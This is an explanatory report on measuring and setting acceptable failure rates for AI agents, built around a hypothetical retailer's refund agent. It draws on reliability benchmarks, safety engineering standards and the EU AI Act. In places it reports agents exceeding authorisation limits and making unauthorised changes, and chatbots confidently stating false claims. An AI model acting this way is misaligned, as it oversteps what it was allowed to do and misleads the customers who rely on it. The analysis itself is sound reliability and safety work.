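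Tool faults, in contrast, had little effect, and most agents scored at or near 1.00. However, the test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would therefore reach the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their changes cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

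Newer models break rules far less often. The rules for the airline agent include checking the customer's identity, making no unauthorised changes and charging or refunding the correct amount. GPT-4o found violations in 64.1% of Claude 3 Haiku's attempts, 5.1% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of GPT-5.5's. The last two figures are four and five attempts out of 78, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is a particular concern for the refund agent.

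GPT-5.5 has a combined safety score of 0.96, but its five violations had an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one, the top rating, as 1, so at least one of the five must have been rated high.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. On the tracker, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87.

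The two scales aren't comparable, though. An agent that fails five times out of six still gets 0.69 for reliability, which leaves a better agent little room to score higher. This is partly because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku scored almost as well as GPT-5.2 for outcome consistency on τ-bench, and the least accurate agent on GAIA, which got 12.9% of the questions right, tied for the highest score.

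The disagreement is partly about what "reliability" means. By the engineering definition, a lower failure rate means higher reliability. The failure rate on the 26 airline tasks was 79.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 20.5% for GPT-5.5. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as the rate of failures and reliability as the nature of those failures. They designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise reliability scores.

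They depart from the engineering definition of reliability because it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions, and a general-purpose agent has none of these. That reason is fair for GAIA, where the agent might visit any website, but less convincing for a retailer, which can define a wrong refund and has records of what its customers ask for.

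The conclusion also depends on how the scores are combined. On τ-bench, overall reliability rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. More than 80% of the increase came from the Brier score, and none came from robustness. A retailer that never uses the agent's confidence ratings would have little reason to give them a third of the weight. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable and advise users to look at the individual measures.

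The choice of scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, may matter even more. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model's scores on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, as 42% with one scaffold and 33% with another. Princeton's *HAL* leaderboard reports that a third scaffold, built on Claude Code, did so much better that the team declared the benchmark solved, partly after correcting some grading errors. Rabanser and colleagues used the scaffold that scored 33% for GAIA. Agents with better scaffolds might also repeat their successes more often, but their study can't show whether they do, because it used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

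A few other details make comparisons between old and new models less certain:

- Reasoning models ran with their default settings, while most of the older models ran at temperature zero. This could make the newer models look less consistent than they would be under equal conditions.
- GPT-4o judged the rule violations, and the team has yet to check its judgements against human ones.
- In the first version of the study, agents could find some of the GAIA answers in a file or on websites. The team has since blocked these routes.
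- An error in the original consistency formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in the post come from that formula, so they aren't comparable with the current ones.

Rabanser and colleagues reply to two general objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, so reliability needn't be measured separately. They agree that this holds for a model that never fails, but say that current models are far from that point and can still differ as Agents A and B do. The second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. They answer that users can leave out any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

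In the post they also consider how they could be wrong. High enough accuracy might make the other measures unimportant, although they think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999%. They add that a straight line through the existing scores would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but it seems a better one than the straight line.

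The tracker's newest results cover the same models as the final paper, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team reports that all the new models were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the evidence stops at models released in May 2026, a long time ago in this field.

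The claim that reliability lags accuracy holds for consistency between runs, especially on open-ended tasks. But it is misleading about how often agents fail, because failure rates have fallen quickly. An 80% success rate on difficult airline cases would still be much too low for the refund agent, whether we call the problem reliability or accuracy.

The study also changes one condition at a time, whereas a real customer may write an unclear message on a day when the payment system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies the number of repeats, the changes to the task and the severity of tool faults together, and judges each run by its final state. The models it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, but the design is closer to what a retailer would need.

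### Does an agent know when it has failed?

An agent that fails on 5% of cases would be much less of a problem if it could identify them. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Confidence ratings could help, for instance as a way to choose which cases go to a person, but only if they are lower for failures than for successes.

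An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without distinguishing its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the failures. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate the two. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

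| Model on τ-bench | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.837 |

The last column shows the Brier score, 1 − p(1 − p), that an agent with success rate p would get by always reporting p as its confidence, without any information about individual cases. Claude 3 Haiku did far worse because it was very overconfident. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better, so most of its high predictability score comes from confidence estimates that roughly match its overall success rate.

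Its discrimination of 0.72 does suggest that its confidence scores partly separate successes from failures, although the figure rests on only 16 failures. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether accuracy would rise if each agent declined the cases in which it had the least confidence. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if they had declined cases at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

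Asking the agent afterwards may be a poor way to gauge confidence in its result. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a method for estimating confidence from signals across the agent's whole run, using a simple statistical model. The method beat strong alternatives on calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks, and worked in new domains without retraining. Rabanser and colleagues considered trained predictors of this kind but judged them impractical for typical customers, because training requires examples with known outcomes. A retailer with thousands of closed refund cases might be able to supply such examples.

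Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent should count as successful when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. A test like τ-bench checks only the final database, so an agent that stops when in doubt would usually fail the task. Testers who want cautious agents would have to record these handovers separately and count how many were unnecessary.

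### How errors add up over long tasks

Most of these tasks are short. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and one error ruins the task, the chance of success is sⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

This formula underestimates reliability when the agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 90% of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, it may see that the name doesn't match and go back, but it can't undo a payment to a stranger. The number of steps it can't undo therefore matters more than the total number.

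The agent also has to notice the error. The high scores for fault robustness come from explicit failures, such as a timeout or a server error. If an agent refunds £400 instead of £40, the payment system returns a normal confirmation, so a good fault robustness score is weak evidence that the agent would catch the mistake.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy in 1% of cases, gets every step wrong in those, and makes no other mistakes. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the agent completes 99% of tasks, however many steps they have. Errors can also make later errors more likely. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative and stuck to false claims during long conversations, so Microsoft limited how long conversations could be.

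Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates doesn't give the rate at which they fail together. If two such agents each fail on 1% of cases, the chance that both fail on the same case could be as high as 1%, instead of the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. In some of the experiments, agents that passed work down longer chains of command exceeded their authorisation limits more often, even when they completed more tasks.

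### Long tasks at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating this time to the agent's success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is much shorter. It was about a fifth as long in METR's original 2025 paper on the measure.

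If errors accumulated at a constant rate, the gap would be smaller. An agent with a 50% chance of completing ten hours of work would have an 80% chance of completing about 3.2 hours, whereas a fifth of ten hours is only two. The difference suggests that factors besides length make a task hard. Agents fail on some short tasks and complete some long ones, so the time a task takes a human is a rough guide to whether an agent will succeed.

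METR's curve also gives a sense of how far an impressive horizon is from reliable work. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so the 50% and 80% horizons determine the rest. For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and the same ratio of five to one, the results would be:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
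| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

The bottom rows are rough estimates. They depend on the exact shape of the curve far from most of the data, and a few ambiguous or wrongly graded tasks could change them a lot. If the error rate were constant, for example, the 99% horizon would be about nine minutes. Either way, an agent that can often do a day's work may be unable to do a few minutes' work with 99% reliability.

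A time horizon also averages over different tasks, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to repeat a success. At its 80% horizon, an agent might succeed on four runs in five of every task, which gives a pass^8 of 17%, or it might always succeed on four tasks in five and always fail the fifth, which gives a pass^8 of 80%. A retailer would have to run each of its own refund cases several times to find out which kind of agent it would be getting.

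## How low should the error rate be?

To judge whether its agent is good enough, the retailer needs a permitted failure rate to compare with the measured one. It should choose the permitted rate before seeing any test results, because otherwise it may settle for whatever rate the agent achieves.

The retailer can base its limit on the error rate on how bad a failure would be, the level of risk people already tolerate, how often its own staff make mistakes, or what mistakes cost. For the same agent, the resulting limits can differ by a factor of thousands.

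### Targets based on severity

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have long had to set numerical reliability targets. Their main reference is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

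Engineers choose between two sets of bands based on how often the function has to act, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). For a function that acts at most once a year, like a home smoke alarm, they use the average probability of a dangerous failure per demand. For one that acts more often or all the time, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

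| Level | At most one demand a year: dangerous failures per demand | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest figures, 1 in 100,000 per demand and 1 in a billion per hour, are the lowest targets that IEC sets for any single system. IEC considers them the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

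Writers on AI sometimes confuse the two scales. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4, the strictest level, as requiring a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. That is stricter than SIL 4 requires on the per-demand scale, but on the hourly scale it is the upper limit of SIL 1, the most lenient level.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) compares the 80% to 99% accuracy typical of AI models with the hourly limits for railways, and concludes that the models fall short. But accuracy per prediction can't be compared with an hourly limit until we know how many predictions the model makes in an hour and how many of the wrong ones cause danger. The conclusion is probably still right. To reach SIL 4, a model that made one prediction an hour with 99% accuracy would need other safeguards to stop all but one in a million of its errors.

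IEC 61508 leaves engineers to work out each function's level from the risk. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a tank whose pressure exceeds the design limit once every five years, but the company can tolerate this only once in 10,000 years. The safeguards must make the event 2,000 times rarer. One function that fails less than once in 2,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3, would be enough. Engineers could also combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with a separate device that fails once in 20, provided that the two fail independently.

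Aviation links the permitted rate directly to the severity of the outcome. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives approximate upper limits for large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
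| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, applies to each separate failure condition, such as the loss of a particular control, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally among them gives one in a billion for each.

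The same kind of division can produce a limit for an AI component. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for the signs themselves, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. After analysing everything that could cause this failure, Pai allows the image-recognition component four missed signs per 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit becomes two misses per 10,000 signs. The component has 12 images in which to spot each sign, so the permitted miss rate per image differs from the rate per sign.

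The main objection is that these numbers are better suited to hardware that wears out than to software with design mistakes. IEC accepts that the probability of such systematic failures generally can't be calculated. It lets engineers claim the target rate for a function if they have met all the standard's requirements for design, testing and documentation. Pai notes that aviation doesn't apply numerical targets to conventional software, and instead requires more rigorous development when a failure would be more severe.

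An agent's reproducible failures are systematic in this sense. A retailer that takes a target from IEC 61508 without the engineering process behind it therefore has little reason to believe that the agent meets it. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition doesn't permit AI in safety functions in any case, partly because training data specifies a model's behaviour only implicitly.

The retailer can still follow aviation's practice of setting much stricter limits for errors with worse consequences. The FAA also has a rule that doesn't depend on estimating probabilities. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. For the retailer, this would mean that no single wrong decision by the agent could empty the company's bank account.

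### Risk that people already tolerate

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the risk to an individual. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is intolerable for workers. For members of the public, who haven't chosen the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

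Between these limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). As Lundteigen explains, an operator may reject a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The closer the risk is to the intolerable region, the more the operator should be willing to spend.

An invented example shows how much of the work ALARP does. Suppose an agent handles emergency calls about gas leaks for a million people. Each person calls once every ten years, and one in every 100 wrongly closed cases kills the caller. If the agent wrongly closes a share p of cases, each person's annual risk of death is

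0.1 × p × 0.01 = p / 1,000

The HSE limit for the public would then allow the agent to wrongly close 10% of cases, which would kill about 100 people a year. At the broadly acceptable level, it could wrongly close 0.1% of cases, which would kill about one person a year. The limits cap each person's risk, regardless of how many people share it.

Under ALARP, the company would have to reduce the risk further if it reasonably could. Suppose an employee could phone back after each of the 100,000 calls, at £2 a call, and catch 90% of the wrongly closed cases. Even at the lower error rate, these follow-up calls would save about 0.9 lives a year for £200,000, or roughly £220,000 per life. British transport planners value preventing a death at around £2 million, so the company should pay for the follow-up calls.

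HSE's figures are about death, but most agents handle money, information or people's time. Nobody has established a comparable limit for the annual risk of a person's data being disclosed, so the retailer would have to invent one. There is also no fixed ratio of cost to benefit that counts as "grossly disproportionate". But ALARP still applies well beyond fatal risks, because it treats a permitted rate as a ceiling. If a cheap check would halve the number of wrong refunds, the retailer should add it even if the agent is already within its limit.

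### Doing at least as well as people

The refund agent replaces employees who also make mistakes. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than they did, and its mistakes are no worse, customers seem to have little reason to object.

How often people make mistakes depends heavily on the task. HEART is a method that British engineers developed in the 1980s to estimate human error in industries such as nuclear power. Its starting error rate is 2% for routine, practised work that people do quickly and that needs little skill. For a completely familiar, well-designed task with time to correct mistakes, the rate is 0.04%, or 50 times lower. Refund work could fall at either end of this range.

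Direct observation can also reveal many more errors than people expect. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (2002), Barker and colleagues watched nurses give medicines, compared each dose with the doctor's order, and found errors in 19% of doses. Many were doses given at the wrong time, and only 7% of the errors were potentially harmful. An agent with the same error rate could be far more dangerous than the nurses if it made different kinds of errors.

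The retailer therefore needs to measure its staff's error rate, using the same definition of failure it will use for the agent. It could recheck 2,000 closed cases chosen at random. If 20 had the wrong amount, the baseline would be about 1%. Counting complaints would miss most overpayments, because few customers complain about receiving too much money. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports also can't give a failure rate unless someone has recorded how much work the system did.

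A fair comparison also requires measuring the agent and employees on similar cases. Suppose the agent passes difficult cases to employees and gets 0.5% of the remaining easy ones wrong. If employees would get only 0.2% of those easy cases wrong, automation has more than doubled the error rate on them, even though the agent's error rate is lower than the employees' overall rate of 1%.

Automated driving is the best-documented comparison of this kind. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). By January 2025, the cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries.

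It would be hard to explain all of these large differences by the choice of comparison, but the choice does matter. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The recent American average is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect fewer than one over the distance Waymo had driven. It therefore takes far more miles of data to support a claim about deaths than one about injuries.

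Few jobs have error records as good as those for driving, where exposure is measured in miles and the law requires people to report serious crashes. Most companies have never measured how often their office staff make mistakes, so they would have to do this before automating the work.

### Mistakes that many copies share

An agent and a group of employees with the same error rate can make very different numbers of errors in a bad year. Suppose the retailer changes its refund policy, affecting 1,000 cases split equally among 50 employees. Each employee has a 2% chance of misreading the new policy, independently of the others. On average, one employee misreads it and gets 20 cases wrong. The chance that more than 100 cases go wrong is below one in 1,000.

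Now suppose an agent handles all 1,000 cases, with a 2% chance that its model misreads the policy in the same way every time. The expected number of wrong cases is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that none are wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are. Running 50 copies of the model doesn't change this, because if one copy misreads the policy, they all do.

Employees don't always fail independently. A badly written policy could confuse most of them, or they might all have had the same poor training. But they ask one another questions, and someone may notice a colleague doing a task differently. Identical copies of a model don't differ in this way, so they lack the disagreement that could reveal the problem.

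The effect extends beyond one company. If a model mishandles a certain kind of foreign address, every shop that uses the model could refuse valid refunds to a customer with that address. With human staff, the same customer would probably get a different answer at the next shop, or from the next employee. So matching the average human error rate isn't enough for an agent that works at scale. The retailer should ask for a lower error rate than its employees achieve, and set a separate limit on how many cases can go wrong before someone stops the agent.

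### What mistakes cost

A company can also treat errors as one cost among others. It should automate if the agent's errors, safeguards and running costs add up to less than the full cost of the alternative, including the alternative's own errors:

N × Σ pᵢLᵢ + S + R < C, summed over all kinds of failure i

Here N is the number of cases a year, pᵢ is the probability of a failure of kind i, and Lᵢ is its average cost. S is the cost of safeguards, R is the running cost, and C is the full cost of the alternative.

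In an invented example, employees cost £3 a case and get 1% of cases wrong, and each error costs the retailer £25 on average. For 100,000 cases, C is £325,000. The agent costs £10,000 to run and its safeguards cost £65,000. If its errors also cost £25 each, the retailer saves money as long as the agent gets less than 10% of cases wrong, which is ten times the employees' error rate.

That result should make anyone suspicious of the calculation. Its main fault is that it omits the customer's lost time and worry, which don't appear in the retailer's accounts. If these add £50 to the loss from each error, the break-even failure rate falls from 10% to 4%. The rule can be reasonable for society as a whole, but a company that counts only its own losses can use it to justify far too many errors.

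Averages also give too little weight to rare disasters. A 1% annual chance of losing £10 million adds only £100,000 a year to the expected cost, but the loss would bankrupt a retailer with £2 million in reserve. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety results as hard constraints for a similar reason. It seems sensible to set fixed limits on the most serious failures first, then use expected cost to decide about the rest.

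Within those limits, the method has an advantage over the other three because it also counts the benefits of automation. If the agent pays refunds in a minute and the employees have a two-week backlog, insisting on a very low error rate makes every customer wait.

### Does autonomous work need 99.9%?

Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work, which comes closer to a general threshold. They argue that below this range, it still matters whether anyone can predict which cases will go wrong.

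They present this range as a judgement and don't derive it from costs or a particular use. For 100,000 refund cases a year, it means between one and 100 failures. Whether that is good enough depends on what the failures are. Even one disclosure of another customer's data a year might be far too many, while a limit of one clumsy note a year would be needlessly strict.

Rabanser and colleagues restrict the claim to high stakes, and they accept lower reliability in tools whose output a person reviews. Some autonomous tasks also have low stakes. Suppose an agent sorts 100,000 messages a year into folders, and an employee who finds one in the wrong folder moves it at a cost of 50p. At 95% accuracy, correcting the errors would cost £2,500 a year. Requiring 99.9% accuracy would save at most £2,450 a year, so it wouldn't be worth spending more than that on the improvement.

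Reversible mistakes are harder to classify, because someone has to notice them before they can be reversed. If the agent pays a customer £4 instead of £40, the customer will probably complain and the retailer can send the other £36. If the agent pays £400, the customer may say nothing. Suppose the agent makes 500 errors of each kind a year, and customers report 90% of the underpayments and 10% of the overpayments. The retailer would be left with 50 uncorrected underpayments and 450 uncorrected overpayments. Reversibility is therefore a poor reason to relax the limit unless the retailer knows how many of the errors are noticed.

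The number of tasks also matters. At 99.999% reliability, an agent that handles a billion tasks a year still fails 10,000 times. Predictability would remain valuable, because the developer could find and fix failures that follow a pattern. The argument for a high threshold is convincing for tasks in which one failure does serious, lasting harm, but it doesn't establish a figure that would suit autonomous work in general.

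### Limits for the refund agent

The retailer can now combine the methods. Suppose it decides that the agent may disclose another customer's data no more than once in ten years. The agent handles a million cases in that time, so the limit is one disclosure per million cases.

If disclosures occur independently at exactly that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one in the first year and a 63% chance of at least one in ten years. If the business grows to a million cases a year, the same rate per case would mean an average of one disclosure a year. The retailer should therefore write down both the yearly limit and the number of cases it assumes.

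The agent works all the time, so the relevant scale in IEC 61508 is the hourly one. One disclosure in ten years is about 1.1 per 100,000 hours, which is slightly too frequent even for SIL 1, the least strict level. On the per-demand scale, one in a million would be ten times lower than the lowest target for SIL 4, the strictest level. The levels apply to safety functions and not to refund agents, but the comparison shows how misleading it can be to use the wrong scale.

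The retailer may also need to divide the limit among possible sources of disclosure, as Pai does for the warning system. If it will tolerate one disclosure in ten years from all sources, and its website and employees could also cause one, the agent's limit must be stricter. If the agent is allotted half of the total, its limit becomes one in two million cases.

For wrong refund amounts, the staff's error rate of 1% is a better starting point. The retailer might halve it because the agent's mistakes can affect many customers at once. It would then permit 500 wrong amounts a year, which at £25 each would cost £12,500. A full set of limits might look like this:

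| Kind of failure | Permitted per year | Permitted rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Severe and impossible to undo |
| Refund paid to a stranger's account | 5 | 1 in 20,000 | Hard to recover, distressing for the customer |
| Wrong refund amount | 500 | 1 in 200 | Half the error rate of employees |
| Clumsy or misspelt note | 5,000 | 1 in 20 | Low cost, little lasting harm |

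The numbers are invented, and another retailer could reasonably choose different ones. The important point is how widely they range, with the most lenient limit 50,000 times the strictest. It is also hard to show that an agent meets the strictest limit, because even a test with a million cases might not produce a single disclosure.

Together, the limits allow the agent to fail on about 5.5% of cases. Using that total as the only requirement would be a serious mistake. If disclosures rose a hundredfold, from one in ten years to ten a year, the total would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a monthly report. The total could even fall if the agent wrote better notes while disclosing more data.

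The same problem arises when the retailer compares two agents. Suppose one fails on 1% of cases, including ten disclosures a year, and the other fails on 5%, almost always by writing a clumsy note. The first has the lower overall failure rate but makes a hundred times as many disclosures as the limit allows, while the second may be acceptable.

Errors in the same class can also differ in size. Sending one customer's order history to the wrong person and exporting 50,000 customers' records are both disclosures, but the second should have its own class. For that class, the FAA's rule about single failures is more useful than an error rate. The retailer can follow the rule by not giving the agent the ability to export records in bulk.

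### Who accepts the remaining risk?

An agent that meets every limit in the table will still pay hundreds of wrong refunds a year and may eventually disclose someone's data. Whoever approves the limits accepts this risk. Lundteigen notes that such thresholds are hard to set because each one implies that some harm is acceptable.

The manager who chooses the limits in the table has an incentive to set them too high, because the retailer keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the harm. The customers probably don't know that the limits exist. They also have no equivalent of the public regulator in aviation, which decides on passengers' behalf and doesn't profit from the flight.

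The retailer can reduce this conflict by promising to refund every loss the agent causes and to compensate customers for their time, so that it bears more of the cost of errors. It could also let customers ask for an employee. Neither measure helps someone whose address the agent has already given to a violent former partner, which is a good reason to keep the limit on disclosures well below what compensation payments alone would justify.

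Acceptance should also be explicit. A senior manager with the power to switch the agent off, rather than whichever employee is monitoring it that week, should sign a record of the limits, the expected number of failures, and the people who would be affected by them. The record should also state the model, tools and number of cases it covers, and the acceptance should expire when the model or tools change.

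If thousands of companies use the same model, each can accept the harm to its own customers, but it isn't obvious who should decide whether the risk of the model failing everywhere on the same day is acceptable. The model's provider is in the best position to estimate that risk, though it doesn't know what every customer uses the model for. A regulator could set a limit for society as a whole, but it would need information about use and failures that companies don't routinely share.

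## What do laws and technical standards already require?

The retailer set its limits by its own judgement. No major law or technical standard yet sets a permitted failure rate for an agent like the retailer's. Most of the relevant rules cover riskier systems, and several are still drafts.

The texts also differ in legal force. The European Union's AI Act binds everyone within its scope. IEC 61508, the standard for safety systems, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, only gives guidance on using AI in such systems. A more detailed follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is unfinished. Aviation regulators are working on rules for machine learning, and the governments of the United States and Singapore have begun work on agents.

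| Text | Status in late 2026 | Permitted failure rate | Covers the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose chatbots | Binding since August 2026 | None | Yes, for customers in the EU |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Yes, for safety functions | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | None | No |
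| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Not final | No |
| European aviation rules for machine learning | Proposed in November 2025 | Set for aircraft functions | No |
| US request for information on agents | Consultation, closed in March 2026 | None | Creates no duties |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | None | Yes, if the retailer adopts it |

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

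The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and places few requirements on most other systems. A system can be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a product that needs outside inspection, such as a lift, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, policing and credit scoring.

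Most of the requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The company that uses the system is the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent on a rented model would probably be both.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the rules on risk, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and to remove or reduce them by design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add suitable controls for the risks it can't remove, and inform deployers about them. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or by what measure. In practice the provider will usually judge, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor.

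Article 9's rule on testing comes closest to setting a number. Before releasing a system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The retailer's decision to set its limits before seeing any results would therefore fit the Act well. But two providers of similar systems could choose thresholds of 90% and 99.9% and both comply, if each could defend its figure. The legislators also seem to have expected some failures, since a ban on all failures would hardly need the word "probabilistic".

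The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, again without giving a figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example with a backup. The system's accuracy and robustness must also be consistent throughout its life. This seems to mean a stable level of accuracy, which an agent can have even if its individual runs differ. Agent B, which fails at random on 1% of runs, could meet the requirement as easily as Agent A, which always fails on the same 1% of inputs.

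The two agents would need different instructions, though. Article 13, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider to describe any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. If Agent A's provider knew that the agent always failed on foreign-currency orders, the instructions would have to warn deployers, whereas Agent B's provider would have no such pattern to report.

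Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A lenient assessor might accept a log that records an agent's payments but not what it read, even though nobody could use that log to work out why the agent issued a wrong refund. None of these articles requires a system to give the same output each time it receives the same input.

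Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much human oversight is necessary depends on the system's risk, setting and autonomy.

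An autonomous agent could meet these requirements, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The strictest rule, that two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, covers only remote biometric identification and has exceptions. Being able to reverse an output helps little if the output is a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. The Act doesn't set a share of errors that a supervisor must catch, and experiments are needed to measure how many supervisors do catch.

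### Later dates and missing standards

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by those dates don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model can fail in quite different ways even if the software around it stays the same.

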